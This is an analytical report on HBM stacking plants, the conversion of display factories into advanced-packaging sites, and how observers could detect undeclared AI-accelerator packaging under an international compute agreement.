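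The bonding method affects the equipment more than the building. Samsung and Micron put a film between the chips and press each one down with a heated tool. SK Hynix stacks the chips, melts all the solder in the stack at once, then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Pressing takes longer per chip, so it requires more bonding machines.

Slower bonding takes up little extra floor space. A DRAM chip for HBM covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so the formula used earlier for logic chips gives about 530 per wafer, or 370 if 70% end up in working stacks. A plant that takes in 50,000 wafers a month must bond 18.5 million chips in that time. If bonding machines run 80% of the time, the plant needs about 90 of them at 10 seconds a chip, or 27 at 3 seconds. At 10 square metres per machine, including access, the slower process needs about 600 square metres more. The bonding times are illustrative,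 but even a large error in them would not change the outline of a building.

Hybrid bonding would change the stacking plant more, because its polishing machines and cleaner air would make the interior more like a fab's. AI Frontiers expects future HBM generations to depend on this method because removing the solder makes the stack thinner.

### Stacking plants on memory campuses

The largest current project is P&T7, a packaging and test plant that SK Hynix is building in Cheongju, South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Build 19 Trillion Won Advanced Packaging Fab in Cheongju* lists the company's other plants in the city. M11, M12 and M15 make NAND, the memory used for storage. P&T3 does back-end work, and the new M15X fab makes DRAM for HBM. P&T7 will cost 19 trillion won (about $13 billion), almost as much as the 20 trillion won for M15X.

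The Korea Times' *SK hynix confirms $13 bil. packaging fab construction in Cheongju* (2026) reports that rumours of the project began in June 2025, when SK Hynix demolished an old LG factory on the site. The company confirmed the plan seven months later.

According to SK hynix, P&T7 will occupy a 23-hectare site and have 60,000 square metres of packaging lines on three floors and 90,000 square metres of wafer-test lines on seven. The combined cleanroom area is close to the 160,000 square metres that TSMC planned for the first three phases of Fab 18, on about half as much land.

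Dividing by the number of floors gives about 20,000 square metres for each packaging floor and 13,000 for each test floor. If the two stand side by side, they cover only a seventh of the site. Seven production floors would be unusual for a wafer fab, so an analyst who could count them during construction would have good reason to suspect a test or assembly plant.

SK Hynix's published figures for its construction workforce are inconsistent. The company expects an average of 320 builders a day and a peak of 9,000. Over the 22 months to the original completion date, an average of 320 is about 210,000 worker-days, which a crew of 9,000 would complete in less than four weeks. One of the figures is probably wrong or covers only part of the work. The peak would be more than four times the crew at TSMC's Taichung fabs.

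On a campus like this, an analyst can see the stacking building but may not be able to measure what it uses. If P&T7 shares substations, water treatment or gas supplies with the fabs nearby, campus records will not show how much the building uses, and an analyst would need a meter on P&T7 itself. A fall in stacking could coincide with a rise in DRAM or NAND production and leave the campus total unchanged. Lorry and commuter traffic would be just as hard to assign to one building.

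#### Micron in Singapore and Samsung in Korea

A stacking plant may also stand next to a fab that does not supply it. Micron's new HBM plant in Singapore is part of a complex that makes NAND, where the company has started building another NAND fab with 65,000 square metres of cleanroom (Micron, 2026). The HBM plant's DRAM wafers must therefore come from elsewhere unless Micron brings DRAM production to the site. UDN's *美光星國HBM封裝廠 首部機台移入* cites a source who believes Micron originally added the plant to relieve a shortage of packaging capacity in Taiwan. It also reports suppliers' claims that Micron could adapt its Singapore lines for HBM, but Micron declined to comment on moving DRAM production there.

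Micron plans to spend about $7 billion on the stacking plant and $24 billion on the NAND fab, but expects the plant to create 1,400 jobs and the fab 1,600. An analyst who counted cars outside the complex could not tell which building their drivers worked in.

Samsung's plants are the least documented. *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026), published by the small trade outlet Voltgrid News, lists a Samsung HBM packaging plant with a reported start in 2029. It links to a November 2026 Seoul Economic Daily story whose headline gives the cost as $900 million. Kwon reports that Samsung is also adding HBM capacity at P4, a fab on its Pyeongtaek campus.

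CTV News' *SK Hynix to start AI chip volume production in Indiana in 2029*, a Reuters report, puts Samsung's share of HBM revenue at 21% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Kwon cites a Counterpoint estimate of 33% for the second quarter. Prices, sales from inventory or a different counting method may explain part of the rise. Any real increase in production must have come from existing buildings, so an observer who watched only for new construction would have missed it.

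### A stacking plant on its own site

The Indiana plant is easier to study because no fab stands beside it. *160,000-Pyeong Cornfield Becomes an AI Heartland... 'Made in USA HBM' Gets Underway* (Lee, 2026) describes a visit on 26 August to the 54-hectare site, which had been farmland until a few months earlier. The building will be about 30 metres high, with production tools on the second floor and pumps and exhaust scrubbers on the first.

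An analyst would normally recognise a wafer fab by those features. The arrangement resembles a fab's cleanroom and sub-fab, so an analyst looking at satellite images of the steel frame could mistake the packaging plant for a small fab. The cleanroom will cover about 16,900 square metres, less than a third of one phase of Fab 18, but an outsider cannot see where it ends and the support space begins.

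Cleanroom size is even harder to estimate from site area. The cleanroom equals 3% of the land in Indiana and 65% at P&T7, although the same company is building both plants for similar work. At the other sites with known figures, Amkor's in Arizona and the original Fab 18, it equals 17% and 38% respectively.

Lee reports that the plant should handle about 10% of SK Hynix's 6 million DRAM wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. CTV News gives the planned capacity only as hundreds of thousands of wafers a year. At 50,000 a month, the plant would have 0.34 square metres of cleanroom for each wafer of monthly capacity. That is within the range estimated for TSMC's Zhunan packaging plant (0.3 to 0.65) and far below the 1.9 to 2.9 estimated for a logic fab. The match with Zhunan is less certain than these figures suggest, because Zhunan's cleanroom area is a guess and some of the space in Indiana is for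 research.

#### Water, power and permits

In its leaflet, SK Hynix estimates water use at 2.8 million gallons (10,600 tonnes) a day for rinsing wafers, cleaning exhaust gases and supplying cooling towers. That is about a fifth less than the 13,300 tonnes for an average plant at Chiayi. World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that reports residents' objections, gives a higher figure of nearly 4 million gallons (about 15,000 tonnes) a day.

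The leaflet gives no power figure and says only that the company was negotiating with the local supplier. Water use is a poor basis for estimating power demand. At Chiayi's ratio of nearly 120 tonnes a day per megawatt, Indiana's planned water use would imply about 90 megawatts, or 5.3 kilowatts per square metre of cleanroom. The Kaohsiung logic fab would need only 3.6 kilowatts per square metre if its cleanroom were the size of a Fab 18 phase. A stacking plant is unlikely to need more power per square metre than a leading-edge fab, so the Chiayi ratio probably does not apply to Indiana.

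Outsiders should eventually be able to learn more from local permits. SK hynix's *Construction Plans* lists an air permit that caps total emissions and a wastewater permit that sets limits for named substances. Because the plant will treat its own wastewater before sending it to the public works, an inspector could sample it before it mixes with wastewater from other sites. A sample might distinguish the plant from a fab, but probably not from a CoWoS plant.

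Published water figures might even help outsiders estimate output. In *Responsibility*, SK hynix promises to disclose goals for water withdrawal intensity within a year of starting production and to report progress annually. If it defines intensity as water per wafer, an outsider could divide the utility's total by that number to estimate how many wafers the plant processes. If it uses water per dollar of revenue, as companies sometimes do, the outsider would also have to estimate prices.

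Deliveries remain the best way to distinguish the Indiana plant from a CoWoS plant. The Indiana plant will receive DRAM wafers and base dies and ship finished memory stacks, whereas a CoWoS plant receives those stacks. However, a 25-wafer carrier looks the same from outside whether the wafers hold DRAM, processors or interposers.

### Building dates and changes of plan

| Plant | Cleanroom | Investment | Permanent jobs | Work began | Target |
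|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix P&T7, Cheongju | 150,000 m² | about $13 billion | 3,000 | April 2026 | Completion by end of 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | 16,900 m² | over $4 billion | about 1,000 | April 2026 | Production in third quarter of 2029 |
| Micron, Singapore | – | about $7 billion | 1,400 | January 2025 | Production in early 2027 |
| Samsung, Korea | – | about $900 million (reported) | – | November 2026 (reported) | Production in 2029 (reported) |

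The Singapore plant is the closest comparison to the packaging plants at Chiayi. Micron installed the first tool on 19 November 2026, 22 months after it broke ground, and expects output early in 2027. Chiayi took 19 months to reach tool move-in and 25 to reach production, including stoppages. When work began in Singapore, Micron planned to start operations in 2026, so the project is a few months late.

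The Indiana plant will take much longer. Silicon Semiconductor's *SK hynix promises groundbreaking future for US-Korea AI* gives October 2028 as the cleanroom's opening date, 30 months after full-scale site work began. If production started in the third quarter of 2029, it would come 39 to 41 months after that work began, compared with 27 to 29 months for Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona. SK Hynix's leaflet had promised production by the end of 2028.

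The official groundbreaking is also a misleading guide to when construction started. SK Hynix held its ceremony in Indiana on 27 August 2026, but Lee found that about 90% of the first-floor slab was already finished the day before. TrendForce had reported foundation piling in the spring, and the city and county had approved the grading permit in September 2025. Following local permits would have given almost a year's more warning than waiting for the ceremony.

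Cheongju's schedule, by contrast, has moved earlier. When work began, SK Hynix expected to finish the test lines in October 2027 and the packaging lines in February 2028. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion* reports that the board approved 7.09 trillion won in July to speed up construction. Earlier that month, the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had given the end of 2027 as the completion date, according to Financial News' *SK hynix speeds up Cheongju advanced packaging plant* (2026). If that holds, SK Hynix will finish the building with nine times as much cleanroom roughly ten months before the smaller one. This is further evidence that construction time depends more on the country and the owner's priorities than on the type or size of plant.

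### How much the DRAM fab reveals

All the stacking plants depend on DRAM fabs, which are harder to conceal. Like a logic fab, a DRAM fab needs large cleanrooms, gas supplies, scrubbers and ultrapure water. Hsiao (2026) puts the cost of enlarging one Japanese plant, mainly to make HBM, at about $9.3 billion in *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production*. In the United States, subsidies can also lead to a public review. The CHIPS Program Office published its *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* in July 2024, about three years before Kwon expects that fab to produce its first wafers.

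EUV machines are less useful for recognising a DRAM fab. AI Frontiers reports that China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, relies on older immersion lithography machines and already produces second-generation HBM. An inspector who looked only for EUV would miss its fabs.

HBM also needs many more wafers than the other parts of an accelerator. If each accelerator has eight stacks of 12 DRAM chips and each wafer yields 370 usable chips, making 100,000 accelerators a year takes about 26,000 DRAM wafers, or 2,200 a month. The two-chip accelerators in the earlier estimate need only 380 logic wafers and 520 interposer wafers a month. At Indiana's ratio, stacking the memory would take about 730 square metres of cleanroom, at least twice the estimate for packaging. Making the DRAM would take 4,100 to 6,300 square metres if a DRAM fab needed as much space per wafer as a logic fab, though it may need less.

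Even so, this is a small share of the DRAM industry. SK Hynix alone makes 500,000 DRAM wafers a month, so the memory for 100,000 accelerators would take less than half a percent of its production. Most DRAM goes into phones, computers and servers. An observer who finds a DRAM fab therefore learns that a state could supply a stacking line, but very little about whether it does.

#### Stockpiled wafers and finished stacks

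With a stockpile of DRAM wafers, a stacking plant could keep running after the DRAM fab that supplied it had stopped. The wafers probably keep for years in sealed carriers filled with dry nitrogen. The 26,000 wafers for 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,040 carriers, which, stacked four high, would take up about 50 square metres, the size of a large storeroom. A stock for a million accelerators would need ten times the space and about 4% of SK Hynix's annual DRAM production. A state with such a reserve could shut every DRAM fab on its territory, which satellites could observe, and still run an undeclared stacking line until the wafers ran out.

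A company with a stockpile of finished stacks would not need a stacking line either, and companies have already built large stockpiles. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of advanced HBM to China (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and other Chinese firms reportedly bought 7 million HBM stacks from Samsung in the month before the rules took effect, on top of 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already accumulated. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

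AI Frontiers also estimates that Chinese makers could produce about 7 million HBM units in 2026. The article calls them dies, but its calculation of 600,000 accelerators works only if they are complete stacks. If so, the stockpile would equal nearly two years of Chinese production, though AI Frontiers considers its production estimate highly uncertain.

A stockpile of high-bandwidth memory cannot grow while the fabs are closed or under supervision, and it falls behind newer memory. But a state might accept slower accelerators for a few years, so an agreement that began with inspections of working fabs would miss any memory that had already left them.

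#### A known fab that feeds an unknown line

Diverting wafers from a working fab would be harder to notice than building a new fab. The fab would use the same power, water and gas whether its wafers went to a declared customer or a hidden stacking line. A month's shipment of 2,200 wafers would fill fewer than 90 carriers, which one lorry could probably take in a single trip. The hidden line would not have to be near the fab either. Korean wafers will be shipped to Indiana for stacking, and Micron's Singapore plant will also have to bring in DRAM wafers.

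TSVs provide a better lead inside the fab. Ordinary DRAM does not need them, so an inspector who knew how many wafers had gone through the via-etching machines could ask where those wafers went next and later check the answer against the number of finished stacks. A via-last flow would weaken this method by moving the etching to the stacking plant, where inspectors might not know to look. But that plant would then need its own deep-etching and copper-filling tools, and enough exhaust treatment to make it look more like a fab.

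Equipment sales could reveal a memory-stacking line before it started work. CSIS reports that the 2024 American rules cover advanced machines for making through-silicon vias (TSVs) but still allow sales of TSV equipment for older kinds of chip. Licensing officials therefore have some record of who wants the more specialised tools. But AI Frontiers points out that the same rules leave out hybrid-bonding equipment. Thinning, plating and moulding machines also have many other buyers in the packaging industry.

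The dependence on DRAM is most useful for ruling out countries. A state without a DRAM fab would have to import wafers or finished stacks, and either could appear in customs records or suppliers' accounts. An importer could hide the memory inside another product. AI Frontiers describes reports that, in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it.

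## Converting buildings and switching production lines

Packaging capacity can also grow inside existing buildings, where there are no new foundations or steel frames for a satellite to record. A company can install a packaging line in a building previously used to make something else, upgrade an ordinary packaging line to CoWoS-class work, or switch a working advanced line from permitted products to AI accelerators. Buildings are generally easier to convert for packaging than for logic fabrication. Whether upgrading a line is also easier depends on who does the work, and switching products is probably not easier for packaging.

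| | Packaging line in an existing building | Ordinary line upgraded to CoWoS-class | Advanced line switched to accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A complete set | Precise bonding, thinning and inspection; also lithography, etching and plating if the plant makes interposers | Mostly the same machines, with new masks, carriers and test sockets |
| Air | New filters and partitions, but few in a former display plant | One or two classes cleaner | No change |
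| Vibration | A survey of the floors | Isolation under the most precise tools | No change |
| Chemicals | Plating solutions, solvents, resins and waste treatment | More plating and etching chemicals | Minor changes |
| Software | A new factory control system | Design files that match the customer's | New machine recipes and test programs |
| Customer qualification | For the site and each product | For the process and each product | For the new product |
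| Time | About 8 months to tool move-in, 16 or more to output | 1–2 years for an experienced packager | Weeks to a few months |
| Signs outside | Roof equipment, months of tool deliveries | Some extra exhaust and chemical storage | Almost none |

In customer qualification, a buyer tests whether a site can make its product reliably. The times for existing buildings come from a documented case, and the other times are judgements.

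### The display factory that became AP8

TSMC's largest known conversion is in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. The display maker Innolux closed a production line there at the end of 2023, according to TrendForce's *Innolux Sells 5.5G Factory in Tainan, Continuing Its Path Toward Transformation* (2024). On 15 August 2024 TSMC agreed to buy the plant for NT$17.14 billion (about $531 million). TSMC disclosed the purchase to the stock exchange, but Taipei Times noted that the company did not say what kind of packaging the plant would do. Evertiq's *TSMC acquires Innolux's 5.5G factory in Tainan* gives the floor area as 317,444 square metres, a third of what TSMC planned for the first three phases of Fab 18.

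TSMC was in a hurry because the archaeological finds had stopped work at Chiayi. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024) relays a China Times report that the Innolux plant needed only internal modifications. The report's industry sources believed TSMC bought it mainly to avoid a lengthy environmental review. Outsiders lose a lot of information when a company skips such a review, since the published power and water figures for Chiayi's second phase come from one.

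| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Innolux closes the display line |
| 15 August 2024 | TSMC agrees to buy the plant |
| 2 April 2025 | TSMC inaugurates it as AP8; tool deliveries are due to begin that month |
| End of 2025 | Planned start of small-scale production |
| January 2026 | TSMC says it will install packaging capacity there |
| February 2026 | A press report describes the plant as in use for packaging |
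| Late 2026 | Forecast output of more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month |

TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025) covered the inauguration, and TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple* (2024) gave the production target. If tools arrived on schedule, they began moving in about 8 months after the purchase, compared with 19 months after work started at Chiayi.

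The date of first output is less certain. Production at the end of 2025 would have come 16 months after the purchase, nine months faster than at Chiayi. But in January 2026 聯合新聞網 still reported TSMC's plans for the site in the future tense. A month later, Asia Business Daily reported in *Injecting "Semiconductors" into Idle LCD Fabs* that TSMC was already using the plant. Both could be right if TSMC had started using one part of the building while still equipping the rest.

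The forecast of 40,000 wafers a month comes from a blog, Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026). In its article on capacity, TrendForce expects TSMC to reach 90,000 a month across all its sites by the end of 2026. If both are right, one former display factory will hold more than 40% of the company's CoWoS capacity. A much larger claim, that AP8 will have nine times the capacity of Zhunan, cannot refer to wafers of every kind, because nine times Zhunan's advertised capacity would be about 750,000 a month.

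An analyst could not have worked out AP8's capacity from its size. If cleanrooms take up 17 to 42% of the floor, as at other plants, they cover 54,000 to 133,000 square metres. At the ratio of cleanroom area to capacity estimated for Zhunan, that would be enough for at least 83,000 wafers a month, twice the forecast. The building may be only partly full, or its layout may waste space because Innolux used it for large sheets of glass. The estimated ratio could also be too low, since Zhunan's capacity includes wafers that need little processing.

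AP8 shows that a display building can hold a very large packaging operation, but not that it can hold a complete silicon-interposer line. TVBS News reports that the plant is for CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R, which both replace the full silicon interposer with wiring in layers of polymer. CoWoS-L adds small silicon bridges where the wiring must be densest, but a plant can buy these and avoid the hardest wafer processing.

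The most visible sign of the conversion was probably the delivery traffic. TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant* reported that about 2,000 machines would arrive between April and the end of 2025, or more than 200 a month. An analyst might notice the crates and cranes at a factory that had been idle for over a year. New chillers or scrubbers on the roof would be another clue, though a display plant already has some of both.

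Other packagers are copying the approach. In March 2026 SPIL, a subsidiary of ASE, bought another Innolux factory in Tainan, with 139,000 square metres of floor space, for NT$6.3 billion. UDN's *群創南科五廠63億賣矽品 一筆共創雙贏的交易* reports that the purchase should let ASE install production lines sooner than it could in a new building. SETN's *台積攜友達入先進封裝 利多24台廠* reports a rumour that TSMC also plans to use display plants in Taichung owned by AUO, another Taiwanese display maker.

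### Samsung's survey of the Cheonan buildings

Samsung packages HBM in former display buildings in Cheonan, South Korea. *Lee Jae-yong visits Cheonan plant on day Samsung announces $1B HBM4 milestone* (Lee Jeong-wan, 2026) dates the conversion to the early 2020s. *JY Secures Key AI Memory for the '2,100 Trillion Won Market'* (Kim and Song, 2026) reports that the site now handles the later stages of HBM production and other advanced packaging.

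Samsung is still expanding in Cheonan. Under a November 2024 agreement, it would lease a building from its display subsidiary and install tools from December 2024 to December 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Build State-of-the-Art Semiconductor Facility in Cheonan*. Three years is long for a conversion, but the agreement covers a gradual expansion and gives no date for first output. Park's *Samsung to expand Cheonan chip packaging facility for HBM ramp-up* adds that renting costs less than an ordinary expansion.

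Samsung also surveyed the same Cheonan buildings for use as a logic fab, which allows a direct comparison. TheElec published the findings, and SamMobile's *Samsung wants to convert one of its display plant* (July 2021) repeated them. One building had held a packaging line in 2018, but Samsung would have had to demolish it and build a new one for the fab. Another, which Samsung had rented for packaging, was large enough for a fab but needed earthquake protection and other upgrades. Samsung would also have had to move or close a display line and a battery line.

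The survey suggests that packaging plants can use buildings that are unsuitable for logic fabs. Samsung was considering a fab for 14- and 28-nanometre chips, so a leading-edge fab would probably have needed even more work. But the account comes from an unnamed source, and the fab was only one of several options for the site.

A finished packaging line may still lack a customer. Samsung was already packaging HBM at Cheonan when it signed the 2024 agreement, but Nvidia had not yet approved Samsung's latest HBM. By June 2026 Samsung was supplying the next generation for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. It is unclear from either report whether the memory chips or the packaging had caused the delay.

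### Upgrading an ordinary packaging line

An ordinary packaging line attaches finished chips to a substrate and seals them. For CoWoS-class work, it needs more precise bonding machines, equipment for thinning and handling fragile wafers, and better inspection. A plant that makes its own interposers instead of buying them also needs wafer-processing tools and treatment for the resulting waste.

Contract packagers already have much of this equipment. *TSMC: We Want OSATs to Expand Their Advanced Packaging Capability* (Shilov, 2023) reports that these companies use the same tools as TSMC but perform the steps differently, and that their packages may have slightly different electrical properties. TSMC had qualified ASE and SPIL for the substrate stage but did the chip-on-wafer work itself. It also wanted them to adopt the same design software so customers could analyse the interposer and substrate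 together.

Progress after that was fairly quick. Analysts cited by TrendForce in September 2024 expected TSMC's own capacity to reach about 32,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of the year, and the total including outside packagers to reach nearly 40,000. Outside packagers would then supply up to a fifth of the total, a little over a year after Shilov's article. The forecast does not show how many of the steps they would perform.

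Expense also slows upgrades. Shilov cites estimates that TSMC spent $3.6 billion on advanced packaging in 2022, while ASE and its subsidiaries spent $1.7 billion and Amkor $908 million. A packager earns little on each unit but may have to discard several expensive chips if a step fails. A government that wanted accelerators badly enough could pay for the tools and accept the losses.

Newcomers can take much longer. In 2019, Innolux began converting one of its old display lines to panel-level packaging, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. NOWnews' *台積電點名合作 群創大翻身？* reports that about 70% of the equipment could come from display production. Yet Innolux does not expect to mass-produce its chip-last version, the kind closest to CoWoS, until the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *群創布局 FOPLP 關鍵技術 搶攻 AI 商機*. It must still complete customer validation. Weak demand may explain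 some of those eight years, but having suitable machines was not enough to make Innolux an advanced packager.

TSMC also needs years to bring a new process into production. Its panel-based successor to CoWoS, called CoPoS, was due for equipment validation in 2026, small-scale trials in 2027 and mass production in late 2028 or 2029, according to TrendForce. Each panel is 310 millimetres square and would hold nine packages 100 millimetres square, compared with four on a 300-millimetre wafer. A plant switching to panels must replace the machines that carry and process round wafers, even if its building is suitable.

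#### The case against retrofitting old plants

Rothrock argues that many existing plants cannot be retrofitted for hybrid bonding and other advanced methods, so their owners must build new plants, renovate heavily or find a partner. He adds that panel-level packaging needs yet another plant design, which combines elements of chip and display factories.

Physical constraints support his view. An old assembly hall with low ceilings and a solid ground floor may have no room for the filters and air return that a cleaner class requires. Vibration is another problem, because new isolation mounts can protect a single machine but don't stiffen the floor.

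Vibration matters more for hybrid bonding than for microbumps because hybrid bonding allows less alignment error. A floor that vibrates at frequency f with a peak speed v moves v ÷ 2πf to either side of its resting position. At 10 vibrations a second and a peak speed of 50 micrometres a second, that is about 0.8 micrometres, which is within the 3 to 10 micrometres of alignment error that microbumps allow but more than the 0.3 micrometres that hybrid bonding allows. Part of the movement is harmless because the wafer and the machine move together, and mounts can absorb more of it. Even so, a hall that is good enough for microbumps could be unusable for hybrid bonding.

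Samsung's latest project fits Rothrock's argument. Its Onyang campus, near Cheonan, has traditionally assembled and tested conventional chips. To add HBM packaging, Samsung is constructing a new building with 31,000 square metres of cleanroom, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (2026). It should start operating in June 2028, a year ahead of the original schedule. This is probably the Samsung plant that Voltgrid News listed at $900 million with a 2029 start, but construction alone will cost 6 trillion won (about $4.5 billion). Samsung has not said it rejected the old halls for technical reasons, and they may just be full.

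The tools at Onyang will cost another 40 trillion won, so the building accounts for only 13% of the total cost. Reusing a building therefore saves mostly time.

Rothrock gives no survey of plants or engineering data, and his firm makes its money from companies that buy and sell semiconductor sites. His claim is also weaker when applied to today's accelerators, because CoWoS bonding uses microbumps and a display plant already has clean air and floors built for precise printing. According to TrendForce, TSMC plans to rely more on SoIC, often in combination with CoWoS. But the two processes need not share a building, since one plant could do the hybrid bonding and send the bonded chips to another for CoWoS.

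### Switching an advanced line to accelerators

A working CoWoS line needs little new equipment to change products. The permitted product might be a networking chip or a processor for scientific computing, with a similar interposer and perhaps the same type of HBM. Engineers would need new masks for the interposer wiring, new instructions for the bonding machines, and new carriers and test sockets. The air, floors and main chemicals could stay the same.

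Switching between packaging methods is harder, although TSMC says that its Zhunan plant can shift capacity among SoIC, CoWoS, testing and InFO, a method common in phone processors. InFO and CoWoS share some equipment, but in InFO the chips are placed before the wiring is made, so a line set up for one method may have too few of certain machines for the other. TrendForce reports that TSMC devotes its Longtan plant mainly to processors for Apple, which suggests that specialisation still has advantages.

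Customer qualification could take longer than changing the machines. A common reliability test runs for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and a failure may mean starting again. Samsung plans to build one memory fab as an exact copy of its neighbour so that customers don't have to qualify it separately, according to Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*. The Tribune's *TSMC plans Kaohsiung site expansion to boost semiconductor testing efficiency* reports that TSMC is planning two buildings with reconfigurable facilities in Kaohsiung to speed up the validation of packaging tools and materials by 25 to 50%. These plans suggest that validation is a substantial burden. A government that made accelerators for its own use could shorten the tests and accept more failures.

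Switching even 1% of AP8's capacity to accelerators could matter. At 40,000 wafers a month, that is 400 wafers. With 16 three-reticle interposers on each, they would be enough for about 6,400 accelerators a month, or 77,000 a year, before losses. The plant's power use, staff and roof equipment would barely change. The clearest sign would be the arrival of HBM stacks, if the earlier product didn't use them. If it did, even delivery records might look the same.

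Industry observers already disagree about what individual plants make. Borecraft describes Chiayi as a SoIC site for a future generation of Nvidia chips, whereas Wallstreetcn's sources expected it to begin mainly with packaging for Apple. An observer could not tell from the outside of the building which account is right.

### Moving a logic fab to a newer generation

TrendForce relays a report that TSMC plans to convert Fab 15A in Taichung from making 28- and 22-nanometre chips to making 4-nanometre chips. The new process uses a different type of transistor and needs EUV lithography, which the older processes do not. TSMC would have to replace or add many etching, deposition and inspection tools, and stop production in at least part of the fab during the work.

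EUV machines can also be too large or heavy for an old building. Each weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs a crane overhead, room for support equipment below, and a very steady floor. A 150-tonne machine standing on 40 square metres would put nearly 4 tonnes on each square metre, compared with half a tonne for a 5-tonne bonding machine on 10 square metres. A fab's owner can strengthen a floor, but raising a ceiling or deepening the level below may mean rebuilding part of the plant.

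A suitable shell removes most of these obstacles. Manufacturing Dive reported that tools for TSMC's second Arizona fab were due to arrive later in 2026, about a year before production was planned to start, compared with six months at Chiayi. Part of Arizona's longer wait may be due to its location, because the Taichung schedule allows only three to eight months between machine trials and production. Micron is taking a similar shortcut in memory. Asia Business Daily reports that it bought a finished fab from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC for $1.8 billion and will fill it with DRAM equipment.

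Developing the process takes longer than installing the tools. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in December 2022 and at 2 nanometres in the last quarter of 2025. Research for each began years earlier. A company that already runs a process elsewhere can copy it, but a newcomer has to learn it, and many of the chips on its early wafers will be faulty.

Large chips suffer most from this. In a simple model, the share of working chips is

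Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For the 8.15-square-centimetre chip in the earlier wafer estimate, 0.044 defects give the 70% yield assumed there, or 44 usable chips per wafer. At 0.2 defects, the yield falls to 20% and the wafer gives only 12.

Packaging losses are smaller. In May 2026 TSMC claimed a yield above 98% for its largest CoWoS packages, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). If a beginner managed only 80%, the 44 chips from a mature logic process would go into 22 two-chip accelerators, of which 17 or 18 would work. The immature logic process would yield only six accelerators, even with perfect packaging. A mediocre packaging line can therefore be useful long before a mediocre logic fab is, provided that someone supplies it with good chips.

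### When an older fab takes up packaging

The reverse conversion, from wafer fabrication to packaging, should be easier still. An older fab has clean air, steady floors, and lithography far finer than an interposer requires. To make interposers, it would need machines to etch deep vias, plate thick copper and thin the wafers. Chip-on-wafer work would also require bonding and moulding equipment, preferably in a separate room because cutting and grinding release particles.

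A small fab could make a lot of interposers. Suppose it produces 10,000 older logic wafers a month, and each needs 40 lithography passes. If an interposer wafer needs only eight passes, the same machines could print 50,000 a month, more than AP8's forecast output. These pass counts are illustrative, and via etching or plating would probably limit output before lithography did.

There are few documented examples of a whole fab becoming a packaging plant. TrendForce reports that TSMC may put its first CoPoS pilot line in VisEra, a subsidiary that processes wafers for image sensors, before starting mass production at Chiayi. An outside observer would have trouble noticing such a change because the building would still look like a wafer fab, with similar gas tanks and exhaust stacks, and its power use might even fall. Deliveries of HBM and package substrates would be a good clue to chip-on-wafer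 work, but a site that made only interposers would receive neither.

### How far packaging has the advantage

Packaging plants can use a wider range of existing buildings than logic fabs can. TSMC turned a closed display plant into a packaging site without replacing the structure, while Samsung's survey found that a fab would have required major work or demolition. The advantage is largest for display plants and for halls that will use microbumps, but it shrinks or disappears for old assembly halls that would need hybrid bonding. The owner of an empty modern fab can install logic, memory or packaging tools.

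The advantage is smaller when a company upgrades a line. An experienced packager doesn't need EUV lithography or new transistors and can take over one stage of CoWoS at a time, so it can probably finish sooner than a fab can move from 28 to 4 nanometres. But Innolux spent eight years on panel packaging, longer than the three years between TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre processes. In either kind of plant, experience with the process can matter more than the equipment.

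Logic fabs can probably switch products more easily than packaging plants. A fab that makes phone processors can make accelerators of the same generation on the same machines with a new set of masks, whereas a packaging plant may also need new carriers, test sockets and bonding instructions. Packaging plants also have fewer permitted products to switch from, because AI chips already take more than 90% of CoWoS capacity. If an agreement closed most of that capacity but let a few lines keep working for other customers, those lines could return to accelerators within months, without any construction that a satellite could detect.

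## Hiding an undeclared packaging line or an undeclared fab

A packaging line inside an existing building is hard to notice even when its owner announces it. A state breaking an agreement would announce nothing and try to mislead anyone who looked. Researchers who have assessed whether such concealment would succeed have mostly considered fabs.

### What the published judgements cover

Scher and Thiergart write in one line of an appendix, without giving an argument, that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international rules backed by whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. In their main text, they expect that tracking critical components such as EUV machines would make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years. They also note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and that the chips go through further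 work before they reach a data centre. That work includes packaging, but they do not consider whether a state could package chips in secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten take the more definite view that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today. They argue that the necessary size and complexity make such a fab infeasible to build, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. They do not discuss covert packaging plants.

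Both judgements rest on the difficulty of fabrication, so they have little bearing on a state that already has finished but unpackaged logic chips, called dies. A state with a stock of dies and memory stacks needs only a packaging line to turn them into accelerators. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, observers have to search for hidden accelerators only at the start of an agreement, because every new one then goes straight into a monitored facility. This leaves a gap, since a hidden packaging line could keep producing accelerators after that search ended.

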